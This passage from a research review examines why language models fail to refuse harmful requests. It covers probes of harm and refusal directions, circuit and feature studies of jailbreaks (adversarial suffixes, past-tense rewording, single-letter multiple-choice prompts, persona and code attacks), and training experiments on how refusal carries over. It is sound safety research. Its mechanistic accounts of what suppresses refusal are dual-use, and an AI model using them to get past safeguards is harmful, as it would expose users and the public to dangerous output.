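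Even the first direction barely separated the requests in the fourth tier, which the paper presents as confirmation that the models don't represent the harm. But this is a refusal direction, and it would separate them just as poorly if the models represented the harm elsewhere in their activations without that affecting the refusal direction.

The paper's own classification is more cautious and labels most failures as mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. It classes a few cases in the fourth tier as failures of recognition alone, and no cases as failures of action alone. The researchers did not intervene on the models, and they acknowledge that their evidence for these causes is correlational.

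### Whether matched pairs explain the conflict over Yoruba

The two studies disagree about Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues found an AUC well above chance, while the probes in *Minionese* performed close to chance, although both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Aziz and colleagues didn't include Zulu. One difference between the studies is that PolyRefuse's harmless requests, which come from Alpaca, don't match its harmful ones.

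Punctuation alone can separate harmful from harmless requests when the two sets are not matched. In the copies Llorente-Saguer used, every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request did, so the final punctuation mark gave an AUC above 0.99. He removed it before fitting his directions.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from Alpaca instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same sets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the requests with something harmless and kept the grammar. Probes trained on AdvBench labelled 74% to 79% of these harmless versions as harmful, but the error rate fell to between 0.2% and 17% when the harmless versions were reworded. The probes had evidently learned a lot about the typical form of an AdvBench request. A simple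 classifier based on word counts was also nearly as accurate as the probes on the original sets.

An extension of the invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests in English differ by 4 units in harm and by 2.5 units in topic, at right angles to each other, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The difference between the averages points along (4, 2.5), which is (0.85, 0.53) when scaled to length 1. In Yoruba the difference in harm is only 0.3, but the difference in topic is still 2.5. Along the English direction, the gap between the Yoruba averages is

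$$0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.53 \times 2.5 \approx 1.58$$

which gives an AUC of 0.87. With matched pairs the difference in topic disappears, and even the best possible direction has an AUC of only 0.58. Unmatched requests could therefore account for the whole disagreement.

The models' behaviour also suggests that they recognise harm poorly in Yoruba. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful. Gemma refused 30.4% of harmless requests in Yoruba, but no more than 14.4% in any other low-resource language. Some of these refusals may reflect trouble understanding the language, as Faruna found in smaller models.

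The choice of layer and token could also matter. Aziz and colleagues measured Llama at layer 10 of 32 and Qwen at layer 15, whereas the near-chance results in *Minionese* come from late layers. Those probes also read the last post-instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal, so they may have missed harm that the model recognised earlier. This can't be the full explanation, because Qwen refused only 4% of harmful requests in Swahili, yet the probes still worked for the languages in Swahili's tier.

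Directions computed from unmatched requests can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After removing the punctuation, Llorente-Saguer tested his AdvBench and Alpaca directions on XSTest, whose harmless requests deliberately contain alarming words. The directions ranked harmful requests above these with an average AUC of at least 0.975. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest requests. The two studies used different models and layers, and they also used different measures. A probe can rank nearly every harmful request above the harmless ones, which gives a high AUC, and still flag many harmless requests because its threshold is much too low.

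Matched pairs have their own weakness, because a probe could tell the requests apart by detecting friendly words instead of harm. In one published pair from *Minionese*, the harmful request is for a letter that incites violence and the harmless one is for a letter that encourages peace. If many of the harmless requests are this positive, the friendly words would help the probe most in languages the model knows well, which would exaggerate the difference between the tiers.

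Unmatched requests probably explain much of the disagreement, and the model probably fails to refuse some harmful Yoruba requests because it doesn't recognise the harm. Researchers could settle the question by applying the direction from the high-resource languages to the matched Yoruba pairs, at the same layers and at the last token of the request.

### Harm detection and refusal in a mixture-of-experts model

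Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, also used matched pairs, but they intervened on the model as well. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. In most of its layers, 128 smaller networks (the experts) replace a single MLP, and the layer sends each token to only six of them. They translated 100 harmful requests and their harmless twins into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

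A harm direction was computed for each language from the activations on the prompts. At layer 11 of the model's 19 layers, the cosine similarity between the English direction and those of the Indian languages averaged 0.90, and the similarity among the Indian languages averaged 0.95. The model therefore seems to represent harm in much the same way in all six languages, but the signal was weaker outside English. The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and the English probe was about 7 points more accurate.

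The researchers computed a separate refusal direction by comparing activations at the point of the verdict in responses that refused and responses that complied. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction never went above 0.10. The difference between the two sets of activations grew steadily through the model, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer. So the model detects harm in its middle layers, but the change that produces a refusal comes later and along a different direction.

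Detecting harm still affects refusal. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass through the model made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it for every token the model generated made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time. In this model, refusal seems to build up while it writes out its reasoning.

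Aziz and colleagues found that ablating their harmfulness direction at one middle layer cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. This is compatible with the near-right angle between the harm and refusal directions. Directions at right angles can still interact through later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so both studies support the same order of events, in which a harm signal in the middle layers helps to cause a refusal later on.

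The two harm directions may not be equivalent. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from the final token of the prompt and chose the layer where ablating the direction most reduced refusal. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in a similar way, so this "harmfulness" direction probably also captures a good deal of the refusal signal. That would make its effect on refusal less surprising. Its high AUC would then mean that harmful requests in low-resource languages still push the model towards refusal, but not far enough to make it refuse. This would still be an action failure, but at a later stage than a pure harm signal would suggest.

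Kompella and Mahajan suggest where the signal might get lost. For each layer, they listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly related to harm and compared the lists across languages. The overlap between English and the Indian languages (shared experts as a fraction of all those on either list) was 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at the last layer, no more than chance. If the model relies on different experts in each language to turn recognition into refusal, training in English might strengthen only the experts used for English. This evidence is correlational, and they present it only as a possible mechanism.

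They also found that in Sarvam's last layer, attention works against refusal while the experts promote it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had been answering, and only one of 35 harmless ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by about 9%. Halving attention worked better than doubling the experts' output, which more than doubled perplexity and garbled many of the model's replies.

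A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. In its late layers, attention and the experts again had opposing effects, but the researchers didn't test whether its refusals also build up during generation. Sarvam's developers designed their model specifically for these Indian languages, so its good recognition of harm in Tamil or Punjabi is weak evidence of how a general-purpose model handles Yoruba or Zulu.

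## Circuit and feature studies: what keeps refusal from being triggered

A model can represent the harm in a request and still answer it, so something must go wrong between representing the harm and producing the response. Probes alone can't identify what goes wrong, so researchers trace circuits, the sets of attention heads, MLPs and connections that produce a behaviour, or follow individual features from layer to layer. Most of this work uses adversarial inputs, and only some of the findings apply to requests that are simply reworded or translated.

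### Attention heads that stop reading the request

A few attention heads can carry much of the signal for refusal. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) copied the outputs of six heads in Llama-2-7B from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one. The model then partially refused the harmless request, and doubling the six heads' contributions made the refusal more explicit.

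Arditi and colleagues later studied why adding a certain string of characters to the end of a request can stop a model from refusing. They used a single string that worked on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model refused, each as written, with the adversarial string, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the original requests and for those with random strings. With the adversarial string, they did so much less, about as weakly as for harmless requests.

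To find the source of this fall, they used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Its projection onto the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is therefore the sum of the projections of everything added to it:

$$\hat{r}^\top x = \sum_c \hat{r}^\top o_c$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, such as one attention head. They selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. With the adversarial string, the contributions of these heads dropped sharply, and their attention moved from the harmful request to the string.

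This mechanism is plausible, but Arditi and colleagues didn't test it by forcing the attention back onto the request. The sum also includes only what a head adds directly to the refusal direction, so it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. They point out that the analysis covers one model and one string.

Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that adversarial strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. If both results are right, the string keeps the model from refusing even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

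Some of the harm signal should also survive when a string is added to the end of a request, because each position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The added string therefore can't change the activations at the request's own tokens. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for the refusal signal at those tokens. They used 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in a key word, and copied activations from the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one. Copying was most likely to cause a refusal when done in the middle layers, at the tokens immediately after the harmful word. The effect weakened at later tokens, then partly recovered at the last one.

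Hu and colleagues used this pattern to build a detector and trained it on ordinary safety data that excluded the attacks they planned to test. It caught over 85% of requests with adversarial strings, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Models evidently keep useful evidence of harm at earlier tokens even when the signal at the last token is weak.

Rewording and translation change the tokens of the request itself, so they can weaken the signal that triggers refusal where it first forms.

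### Heads linked to the past tense

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible when a model refuses a request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense. They tested the 100 JailbreakBench requests and 20 past-tense versions of each, using GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. They then sampled one group of requests that the model answered only in the past tense and another that it refused in both tenses.

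For each group they compared a past-tense run with a present-tense run, and estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the difference in output. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$I_{uv} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta z_u \cdot \nabla_v \mathcal{L}(z_k), \qquad z_k = z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')$$

Here $z$ is the activation in the past-tense run, $z'$ is the activation in the present-tense run, and $\Delta z_u$ is the difference in what $u$ passes on. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the output has changed, and $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The formula averages this gradient over $m$ = 100 steps $z_k$ between the two runs, because the gradient at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, then selected the heads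 that appeared only in circuits for the first group.

They found 7 to 11 such heads in each of four models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total. Silencing these heads had the following effects (all rates in per cent).

| Model | Heads found | Past-tense success, before | Past-tense success, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42 | 29 | 28.9 | 34.7 |
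| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51 | 41 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 38 | 34 | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 28 | 22 | 43.5 | 45.1 |

Silencing these heads cut the success rate of past-tense requests by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 points for the same number of random heads. So the heads do matter, but the models still answered most of the requests that had succeeded before. In Gemma, the drop was only four requests out of 100. The models also refused slightly more harmless requests from a deliberately difficult test, so part of the improvement may come from a general rise in refusals.

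The way Park and colleagues selected the heads makes it harder to tell what the heads do. For requests that succeeded only in the past tense, the past-tense run included the model's harmful answer and the present-tense run included a refusal, so both the tense and the answer changed. For requests refused in both tenses, both runs included a refusal, so only the tense changed. A head that appears only in the circuits from the first group might therefore help the model write a harmful answer and have little to do with tense.

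The researchers trained probes on the heads' outputs in Llama to show that the heads process tense. The best two probes distinguished past from present with 73% and 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That is modest, since the verb usually shows the tense. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 test prompts. If so, the 77% has a standard error of about 5 points. Silencing heads that another study had linked to time-sensitive knowledge made almost no difference.

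A further control suggests that the weakness isn't confined to the heads Park and colleagues found. They also trained multipliers for heads' outputs so that Llama would refuse past-tense requests. With the heads from the circuits, this cut the requests' success rate from 42% to 13%. With ten heads outside the circuits, the rate still fell to 25%, lower than the 29% reached by silencing the circuit heads. Training an intervention to produce refusals can apparently partly succeed with almost any heads.

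Park and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm in a past-tense request but doesn't refuse because the tense heads signal a historical question. Their experiments measured tense and refusal, but didn't test whether the model recognises the harm. For that claim they rely on Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can do this and still fail to recognise the harm in a particular request.

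The explanation could well be right, and it matches the summaries of o1's reasoning, which mentioned possible harm and then treated the request as historical. Researchers could test it by measuring the activation along the harmfulness direction at the last token of past-tense requests. If it were as high as for the present-tense versions, the failure would lie in the step from detecting harm to refusing.

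Different disguises also seem to involve different heads. When Park and colleagues repeated the search in Llama using adversarial strings, they found four heads, only one of which was also on the past-tense list. They found two heads for requests rewritten in symbolic logic, neither of which was on the other lists. The lists depend on the researchers' cut-offs, but they give little reason to expect that one set of heads explains every failure.

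### Multiple-choice questions

Changing a question's format can prevent refusal even when its content is undisguised. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both in its original form and as an open question without the options. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen about 1%, across all repetitions. Both models hardly ever refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused when open. On the questions it usually refused when open, Llama chose the correct option about as often as on the rest, so it had the knowledge it normally declined to give.

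To see at which layers the reply took shape, the researchers used a tuned lens, a small trained mapping from the activations at any layer to a prediction of the next word. With open questions that Llama usually refused, the probability of a refusal word rose gradually from around layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal word stayed near zero at every layer.

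At layer 11, open questions that Llama usually refused also had a higher cosine similarity with the refusal direction (about 0.11 to 0.12) than the same questions in multiple-choice form (0.035 to 0.038), which were close to ordinary harmless requests (0.03). The pattern in Qwen was similar but much weaker, and Qwen refused very few of the questions.

In multiple-choice prompts, the instruction to reply with a single letter suppressed refusal, while the options themselves had little effect. Among questions Llama usually refused, the probability of starting with a refusal word was about 50% when the prompt contained the question and its options but no instruction about the form of the answer. Adding the single-letter instruction reduced it to about 5%, and the instruction's exact wording and position hardly mattered. This resembles the competing objectives described by Wei and colleagues,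 since a model that has to reply with one letter has no natural way to begin a refusal.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the attention heads that select the answer letter also suppress refusal. They silenced the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 64–65%, and the probability of a refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Silencing random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, silencing the corresponding heads didn't restore refusal.

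This result is weaker evidence for suppression than it seems, because probabilities must add up to 1. If the letters become less likely, everything else becomes more likely, including refusal words. A language model computes its probabilities from a score for each possible next token, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores. The change in that difference between the refusal word and the correct letter was

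$$\ln\frac{0.05/0.645}{0.0075/0.77} \approx 2.1$$

Silencing heads that raise the letters' scores could easily account for this, without any change in the refusal signal.

Most of the silenced heads are also too late in the model to explain the low projection onto the refusal direction. They are in layers 24 to 31, but the projection is already low at layer 11, and a later layer can't affect an earlier one before the first word of the reply. Something else must have kept the projection low, probably the way earlier layers process the instruction. The late heads may still compete with refusal at the output, but silencing them recovered only about a tenth of the refusals lost when the instruction is present.

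### Harm signals during adversarial attacks

Studies of adversarial prompts disagree about whether a successful attack stops the model from recognising a request as harmful. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined seven attack methods on five models and concluded that attacks move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, strengthen the components that favour agreeing and weaken those that favour refusing. On this view, the model misclassifies the request as harmless. However, a probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests can easily detect refusal as well as harm, so it might label a request harmless when only the refusal signal has disappeared.

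*HARC* separates the two signals by taking their directions from the same two positions that Zhao and colleagues used. It measures both signals at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful attack.

| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Another model rewrites the request until it works | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
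| The request is hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Whether an attack hides the harm may depend on the attack. The persona attack causes an action failure by this measure, while the code attack looks more like a recognition failure.

In the second row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, which contradicts the paper's statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. A high projection at this layer may not be enough to produce a refusal, or the measured direction may include something besides refusal. The researchers computed their prompt directions from AdvBench requests and ordinary conversations, which differ in much more than harmfulness.

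*HARC* interprets the signals during the reply as evidence that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, but too late to stop. That is possible, but the direction for harm in the reply comes from comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so any harmful reply would tend to score highly on it, whether or not the model represents the content as something it should refuse.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads behind this kind of split in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They measured each head's contribution to the refusal direction on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on successful attacks using the same harmful requests. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in the first few layers, contributed less during attacks, while another 17 to 19, mostly in layers 5 to 12, contributed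 more.

When Yin and colleagues pushed eight heads from the first group against the refusal direction, Llama-3-8B went from answering almost none of the harmful requests to answering 95%. When they did the same to 21 random heads, it answered only 4%. The experiment shows that weakening a few early heads is enough to stop refusal, but it doesn't show that real attacks work mainly this way.

The second group sustains what Yin and colleagues call "robust harmful features", so named because they survive the attack, though weakened. In the middle layers, their average activity was 28% lower during attacks than for plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 44% lower in Llama-2. Silencing the second group reduced it by a further 14% and 18%, respectively, so other components must sustain most of what remains.

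It is also unclear that this activity represents harm. The researchers traced each head's contribution back to individual tokens. The words of the harmful request had similar effects on both groups, but the text added by the attack lowered the first group's contributions and raised the second's. The second group may therefore respond partly to text that looks like an attack. Such a response would still help detect attacks, and a detector built on a wider set of signals often identified harmful inputs that the models had failed to refuse. But a request merely rephrased in the past tense has no added text for these heads to respond to.

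None of these three studies tested plain rephrasings or translations. The automated rewriting in *HARC* comes closest, since its output is ordinary language, but the attacker keeps revising the request until the model answers. *HARC* and the study by Yin and colleagues also examined only successful attacks. For Llama-3-8B, Yin and colleagues had 176 usable pairs from about 10,000 attempts, so their findings describe the rare prompts that succeeded.

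### Features that other features hold down

Features let researchers study refusal in finer detail than attention heads do. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo and colleagues found that features involved in refusal become less active when a jailbreak succeeds. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B whose removal turns a refusal into an answer. They also found redundant features that stayed dormant until others were removed.

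A feature can be inactive because nothing in the input activates it, or because other features hold it down. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tried to separate the two. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what an MLP does to its input. Each feature $f$ has an encoder vector $e_f$ that determines what activates it and a decoder vector $d_f$ that it adds to the residual stream. The direct effect of an active feature $s$ on a later feature $f$ depends on

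$$w_{s \to f} = d_s \cdot e_f$$

If this weight is negative, $s$ suppresses $f$. Suppose the rest of the input would give $f$ an activation of 5, and $s$ has a weight of −0.5 and an activation of 4. Then $s$ subtracts 2, which leaves $f$ at 3. If a new wording raises the activation of $s$ to 8, $f$ drops to 1, even though the part of the input that activates $f$ hasn't changed.

Swain and Dutta first looked for features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. In each of five small models, they switched off 50 of these features, one at a time. In every model, at least 78% of the features tested turned one or more refusals into harmful answers when switched off. Switching off the strongest feature did so in 82.5% of the cases where it was active.

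The researchers then had another model reword refused requests until the target model answered, and compared ten important features in each of three models before and after the rewording. Activation fell for 20 of the 30 features, and measured suppression rose for 19 of those 20. In Qwen3-8B, one feature's activation fell from 44.1 to 19.9 as the suppression acting on it more than tripled.

Some of the fall in activation was probably due to how the researchers chose the requests. For each feature, they picked refused requests on which it was especially active, and almost any change to such a request is likely to reduce the feature's activation. A better comparison would include rewritten requests that the model still refused. A feature's importance for refusal also didn't predict whether its activation fell. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature whose removal weakened refusal the most became 16% more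 active after the rewriting.

The intervention is stronger evidence, because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Multiplying the activation of a feature's suppressors by eight reduced the feature's activation by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into harmful answers, compared with 5% when the same was done to random features from the same layers. But the rewritten prompts never raised suppression more than fourfold in the 30 cases. Multiplying the suppressors' activation by four turned 18% of refusals into harmful answers, and multiplying it by two turned 9% into harmful answers.

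Swain and Dutta also tried the reverse intervention. They weakened the suppressors on successful attacks and, in a separate test, restored a feature to its earlier level, but neither change brought back refusal often. They reasonably conclude that refusal depends on several features together. This means that suppression of any one feature explains only a small part of why a particular attack worked.

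### Harm not assembled, too weak, or blocked

These studies point to three ways a harmful request might fail to trigger refusal. The model may never represent the combined parts of the request as harmful. It may represent them as harmful, but produce too weak a signal to trigger refusal. Or it may produce a strong signal that another part of the model counteracts.

In the simplified example used earlier, a model refuses when the projection onto the refusal direction is above 8. Suppose the projection equals the harm signal minus any blocking signal. A direct request has a harm signal of 11 and nothing blocking it, so the model refuses. A reworded request could have a projection of 4 because its harm signal is only 4, or because its harm signal is still 11 and a blocking signal subtracts 7. The projection and the reply are the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by measuring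 the harm signal separately, or by removing the suspected blocking signal and checking whether the model refuses again.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the clearest picture of the first kind of failure. It maps how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku activate one another, including on several versions of a request in which the model had to work out a dangerous word from its letters. When the model refused at once, it had first combined the letters into the word. This activated features for that kind of weapon, which activated features for harmful requests and refusals, and these made the model begin its reply with "I". In a version that partly succeeded, the model wrote the word letter by letter without first combining the letters into a concept, so the same chain couldn't start until the word was already in the reply. The study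 examines a few prompts in detail, so it doesn't show how common this failure is.

Requests in code or cipher are the most likely to fail in this way, but this is hard to confirm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a probe meant to read harmful content from a model's activations when the request was encoded. The probe seemed to work on 14 encodings by a standard statistical test. After comparing these results with those on inputs the model couldn't possibly decode, the researchers accepted only two and withdrew their claims about the mechanism. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) studies a simple cipher more directly. The researchers swap activations between prompts to find attention heads that might trigger the response, then silence those heads to see whether later heads contribute less.

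Ordinary rewording may not have this effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested harmful requests with and without their alarming words. In both cases, a Qwen model refused every request and the score from a harm probe was 0.98. SmolLM2, which refuses less reliably, refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% without them. It refused 12% of harmless requests that contained such words. So these models didn't depend on alarming words to detect harm, and removing those words is unlikely to explain a large fall in refusals on its own. The paper didn't test requests rephrased in the past tense.

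The best evidence that a harm signal can be present but too weak to trigger refusal comes from translated requests. Kompella and Mahajan found a weaker harm signal in the Indian languages they tested than in English, and strengthening it throughout the reply restored most of the missing refusals. The languages seem to share much of their representation in the middle layers, where the model detects harm. A probe could identify the language of a request with 99.6% accuracy in an early layer but only 40% in the middle layers (chance was 17%).

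Borderline requests in English can behave similarly. A forum post, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, examined three requests that Gemma-2-2B answered. In each case, strengthening a feature related to the request's subject made the model refuse and cite that subject. For a question about a laboratory experiment, the feature concerned infectious disease. However, strengthening a feature enough can overcome a block as well as make up for a weak signal, so these results don't rule out the third kind of failure.

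A good test of whether a component blocks refusal is to remove it and see whether refusal returns. Researchers have tried this with the past-tense heads, the heads that select an answer letter and the suppressors of safety features, and each time refusal returned in only a minority of cases. Creating a block artificially prevents refusal much more reliably, as the experiments with early heads and amplified suppressors show. The model might have several overlapping routes to refusal, many of which an attack weakens at once, so that repairing one does little. The blocks that researchers have found could also be a minor cause of the failures.

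Park and colleagues found some direct evidence of blocking for past-tense requests, since silencing heads recovered 4 to 13 points. The requests that still succeeded may have done so because of other blocking heads, a weaker harm signal, or both.

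## Training experiments: what refusal training carries over to new inputs

To find out which parts of refusal training a model needs, researchers have to control the training themselves, because they can't tell from a finished chat model. They can leave out a kind of harm, a language or a way of phrasing requests, then test the model on what they left out. Refusal carries over to these to very different degrees.

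### A notion of harm from pretraining

Refusal may spread easily across kinds of harm because the model already has a concept of harm when refusal training begins. Pretraining text includes laws, crime reports, moral arguments and safety warnings, which condemn fraud, violence and poisoning in similar terms. Refusal training would then only need to link that concept to refusing.

If this hypothesis is right, base models should already treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Training a model to refuse one kind of harm should also make it refuse others, and later training might weaken its refusals while leaving its notion of harm intact.

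Base models refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, an online post, tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, using a template that labelled the user's and assistant's turns. On average, the base versions refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the refusal direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, as it does in chat models.

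However, the pretraining text may already have contained refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both released after ChatGPT, whose replies had by then spread across the web. Readers of the post added that Qwen2's pretraining data included synthetic text and instruction data, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Such base models have arguably already had some refusal training.

LLaMA 1 is a better test because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, often by replying that it didn't understand or couldn't help, but ablating the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. A reply to the post reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13%. Pretraining on ordinary text therefore seems to teach some link between harmful requests and refusal, but a much weaker one than chat models have. That fits Reblitz-Richardson's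 finding that little of the difference between the OLMo-3 base model's representations of harmful and harmless requests lay along the later refusal direction.

Models also seem to retain a representation of harm when fine-tuning weakens their refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 138 models that researchers fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A probe trained on the original model could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones without adjustment. But the harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from general instruction sets, so the probe may have relied partly on differences in style. The result also doesn't show whether the representation of harm came from pretraining or from the original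 safety training.

Safety training probably does more than attach a refusal to harmful requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the individual weights that most help a model write harmful answers and set them to zero, except those that matter for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters this way sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that normally prevent refusal. Removing weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded examples that belonged to both malware and the category they tested.

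In base models, the same procedure couldn't reduce harmful answers nearly as much without also damaging general knowledge. As OLMo-3-7B's training went on, harmful answers became easier to separate from general knowledge, especially after preference optimisation. So safety training produces some of what different kinds of harm share inside a chat model. Like the ablation of refusal directions, this experiment is limited because the developers had already trained the chat models on many kinds of harm.

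### Training on one kind of harm and testing on another

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, ran the experiment that comes closest to settling this question. They first fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B to follow instructions, without any refusal training. This model gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 requests from HarmBench.

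They then fine-tuned copies of this model on sets of 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary requests and half harmful ones. A larger model had criticised and rewritten the answers to the harmful requests according to written principles. The researchers used four sets of principles, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and obedience to humans.

The researchers trained some copies on many kinds of harmful request. They trained a second group only on harassment, excluding examples that also involved weapons, and a third only on illegal acts, excluding examples that also involved misinformation. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the four sets of principles.

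| Harmful requests used in training | Chemical and biological requests | Misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Harassment only | 39.3 (held out) | 26.7 |
| Illegal acts only | 9.0 | 20.5 (held out) |
| Many kinds | 10.1 | 9.1 |

Training on harassment alone reduced harmful chemical and biological answers about two thirds as much as broad training did. Training on illegal acts alone reduced misinformation about 86% as much as broad training did. Harassment and chemical weapons share little vocabulary, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of forbidden subjects.

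Broad training still helped a lot. Models trained only on harassment gave harmful answers to four times as many chemical and biological requests as the broadly trained models did. The low 9.0% rate after training on illegal acts isn't a held-out result, because the researchers removed only misinformation from that training set, and making chemical or biological weapons is illegal.

Del Pinal and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests and on a questionnaire about ethical beliefs, and neither would show whether the models had also started refusing harmless requests. The 500 ordinary examples in each set make it unlikely that the models refuse everything, but don't rule out a moderate rise in refusals of harmless requests. The rewritten answers also explained what was wrong with the request, and training on explanations may generalise better than training on stock refusals. Mistral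 7B came out in 2023, so its pretraining text could include ChatGPT's refusals of requests in the held-out categories. A cleaner test would use a base model pretrained on text from before ChatGPT, compare plain refusals with explained ones, and measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) divides harm differently, into "global" harms that people recognise almost everywhere and "local" ones that depend on a particular culture. One model produced 71.1% fewer harmful answers after training only on local examples, a larger reduction than with any other training mixture. But training on local harms usually helped most with other local harms, so the transfer was incomplete. Together, the two results make it likely that training on examples from only a few categories can give a developer much of the benefit across categories.

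### Between languages and between tenses

Refusal training also carries over between many languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies from 2024. Dang and colleagues found that preference training in English improved a model's answers in other languages, and Li, Yong and Bach found that preference training against toxicity generalises across languages. The second study is about toxic text, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat it as evidence about refusal. A model can learn to avoid toxic wording without learning to decline a request. More direct evidence comes from the open models that refuse most harmful requests in German, Chinese or Thai and lose those refusals when researchers remove an English refusal direction.

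Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that models represent an idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses. They base this partly on earlier work suggesting that models trained mostly on English convert other languages into something close to English internally. If they are right, refusal training on the English concept would also cover its translations, but would not necessarily cover its past-tense versions.

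The first half of this explanation can't hold for all languages, because models fail in low-resource ones. Llama-3.1-8B complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5-14B did the same in Tajik. A weaker version could still hold, in which representations coincide only for languages the model has learned well. Kompella and Mahajan's results fit this version, because the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel but the harm signal was weaker outside English.

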